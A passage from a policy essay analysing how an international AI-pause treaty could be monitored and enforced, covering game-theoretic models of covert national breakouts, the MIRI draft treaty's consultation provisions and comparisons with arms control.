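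The model also assumes that inspectors never raise false alarms and that monitoring uses resources but exposes no secrets. Both problems are familiar from the weapons treaties, and including either would probably make agreement harder. On the other hand, the model considers one decision at a time, and countries that expect to keep renewing a deal have more reason to comply. The model's dates are less reliable than its general conclusion that a late breakout needs less time if chips accumulate while the most advanced systems do not improve.

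Deterrence in this model is also not enough for a treaty meant to prevent even one breakout. With just enough monitoring to make cheating unattractive, a government that cheated anyway would still succeed 68 percent of the time. To cut that to 10 percent at the start of the pause, each country would have to spend about 5.2, more than three times what it gains from the agreement.

### Which breaches consultation and help could cure

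Many breaches of an AI agreement would probably be innocent, at least at first. The table sorts likely examples by the causes Chayes and Chayes identified.

| Breach | Possible innocent cause | Managerial remedy | Sign of deliberate cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips missing from a declaration | Poor sales records | Help with the count; a corrected declaration | The chips turn up in a hidden building |
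| A training run slightly over the limit | Disagreement over how to count calculations | A technical ruling; a halt to the run | Developers keep splitting or mislabelling runs |
| Work close to banned research | Vague definitions | Advance rulings on what the ban covers | The team conceals its work |
| Small clusters still outside monitored sites | Lack of time or money | Engineers, funds and a new deadline | The owner uses the delay for forbidden training |
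| A company breaks the rules behind its government's back | Weak domestic policing | Training for regulators; domestic penalties | The government protects the company |
| A state-run secret project | None | None likely to work alone | The project itself |

The MIRI draft has several managerial provisions for cases in which no one intends a violation. Researchers could ask the technical body whether a project falls under the ban, and national agencies would stay in contact with people whose work comes close to it. A scientist who accidentally found a forbidden result could report it through a secure channel. A government that discovered a training run above the permitted size would have to report and stop it, but could ask for permission to resume.

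Another clause in the draft works against this by presuming that any unauthorised development over the training limits aims at superintelligence. Accusers would not have to prove intent, which helps when a government is secretive. But an honest miscount could expose a country to sanctions or even an attack, so an official who discovered one would have a reason to hide it. Iraqi officials faced much the same dilemma. Exempting errors that a government promptly self-reports would reduce the problem.

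Whether a violation calls for managerial or enforcement remedies also depends on who owns the AI companies. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement doubts that a government that believed in superintelligence would leave it in private hands. If governments took over the companies, they could no longer blame a forbidden training run on a firm they had failed to supervise.

Technical help cannot end a secret state project, because the government is able to comply and has decided not to. Consultation might still help expose the project by committing the government to an explanation that others can check, such as the Soviet claim that the Krasnoyarsk radar was for space tracking. But consultation has to be quick. The Krasnoyarsk dispute lasted six years, and Gan's response windows last months. The MIRI draft's five-day limit is one of its better features, because a government that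 stalls past it commits a second violation that everyone can see.

### Is AI a harder case than weapons?

Arms control has survived much cheating because no single violation decided the contest between states. Scher and colleagues think an AI agreement would have no such margin, because one superintelligence built anywhere could kill everyone. Progress could also be very fast near the end. In Gan's model, going at full speed from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field takes 18 months, and the second half of that progress takes only about three of those months. Sanctions usually work far too slowly to stop progress at that pace.

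One reply is that a shared danger also makes cheating less attractive. With Gan's numbers, a government that puts the risk of catastrophe from its own secret breakout at 20 percent is tempted to cheat. At 34 percent, with nothing else changed, cheating is worth no more than compliance, so deterring it requires no monitoring. But each government has to guess what the other believes, and a leader who trusts his own engineers may think the danger applies only to his rivals.

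Fear of catastrophe also weakens the threat to respond to cheating. When Gan uses the 80 percent risk of catastrophe that his simulation gives for a full race, the leader would rather stay paused than restart after discovering a breakout. The follower knows this, so monitoring cannot deter it from cheating. The threat would become believable only after about six months of safety research had made a race survivable enough, and at the standard monitoring cost, cooperation could then be sustained only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Sabotage or air strikes could stop the cheater without restarting the race, but they might start a war.

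A second reply is that a hidden project would be short of computing power, since inspectors would be watching most of the world's chips. How much this helps depends on how many of the leader's ideas leak to the project. In Gan's main example, the follower does only as much of its own research as 1.7 percent of the leader's computing power would support, but it catches up in 12 months because it absorbs so many of the leader's ideas. Without those ideas, catching up would take about 20 months by his formula. If tracking also kept the project from adding chips, it would take about 39 months under the same assumptions.

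Protecting research secrets could therefore gain as much time as counting chips. This is a problem for Plan A, under which developers would open up their research. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* presents this openness as a way to learn which methods are dangerous and stop using them, but a covert project could also use it to learn which methods work best. Gan may overstate this risk, because he assumes a follower can absorb ideas without needing chips to test them.

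A short lead also may not be decisive. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader, but the leader resumes on schedule and still reaches the final stage first, at month 39.6. The breakout helps the follower only if it can use its temporary lead, for example to attack or sabotage its rival.

Closely matched rivals have less protection. A follower with as much computing power as the leader could close a six-month gap in 4.4 months without borrowing any ideas, which is too fast for an agreement to hold at Gan's standard monitoring cost. If the two countries are also equal in ability, a cheater moves ahead at once. At the same monitoring cost, cooperation could then be sustained for about a year if a lead must reach 12 months to be decisive, but not at all if six months is enough.
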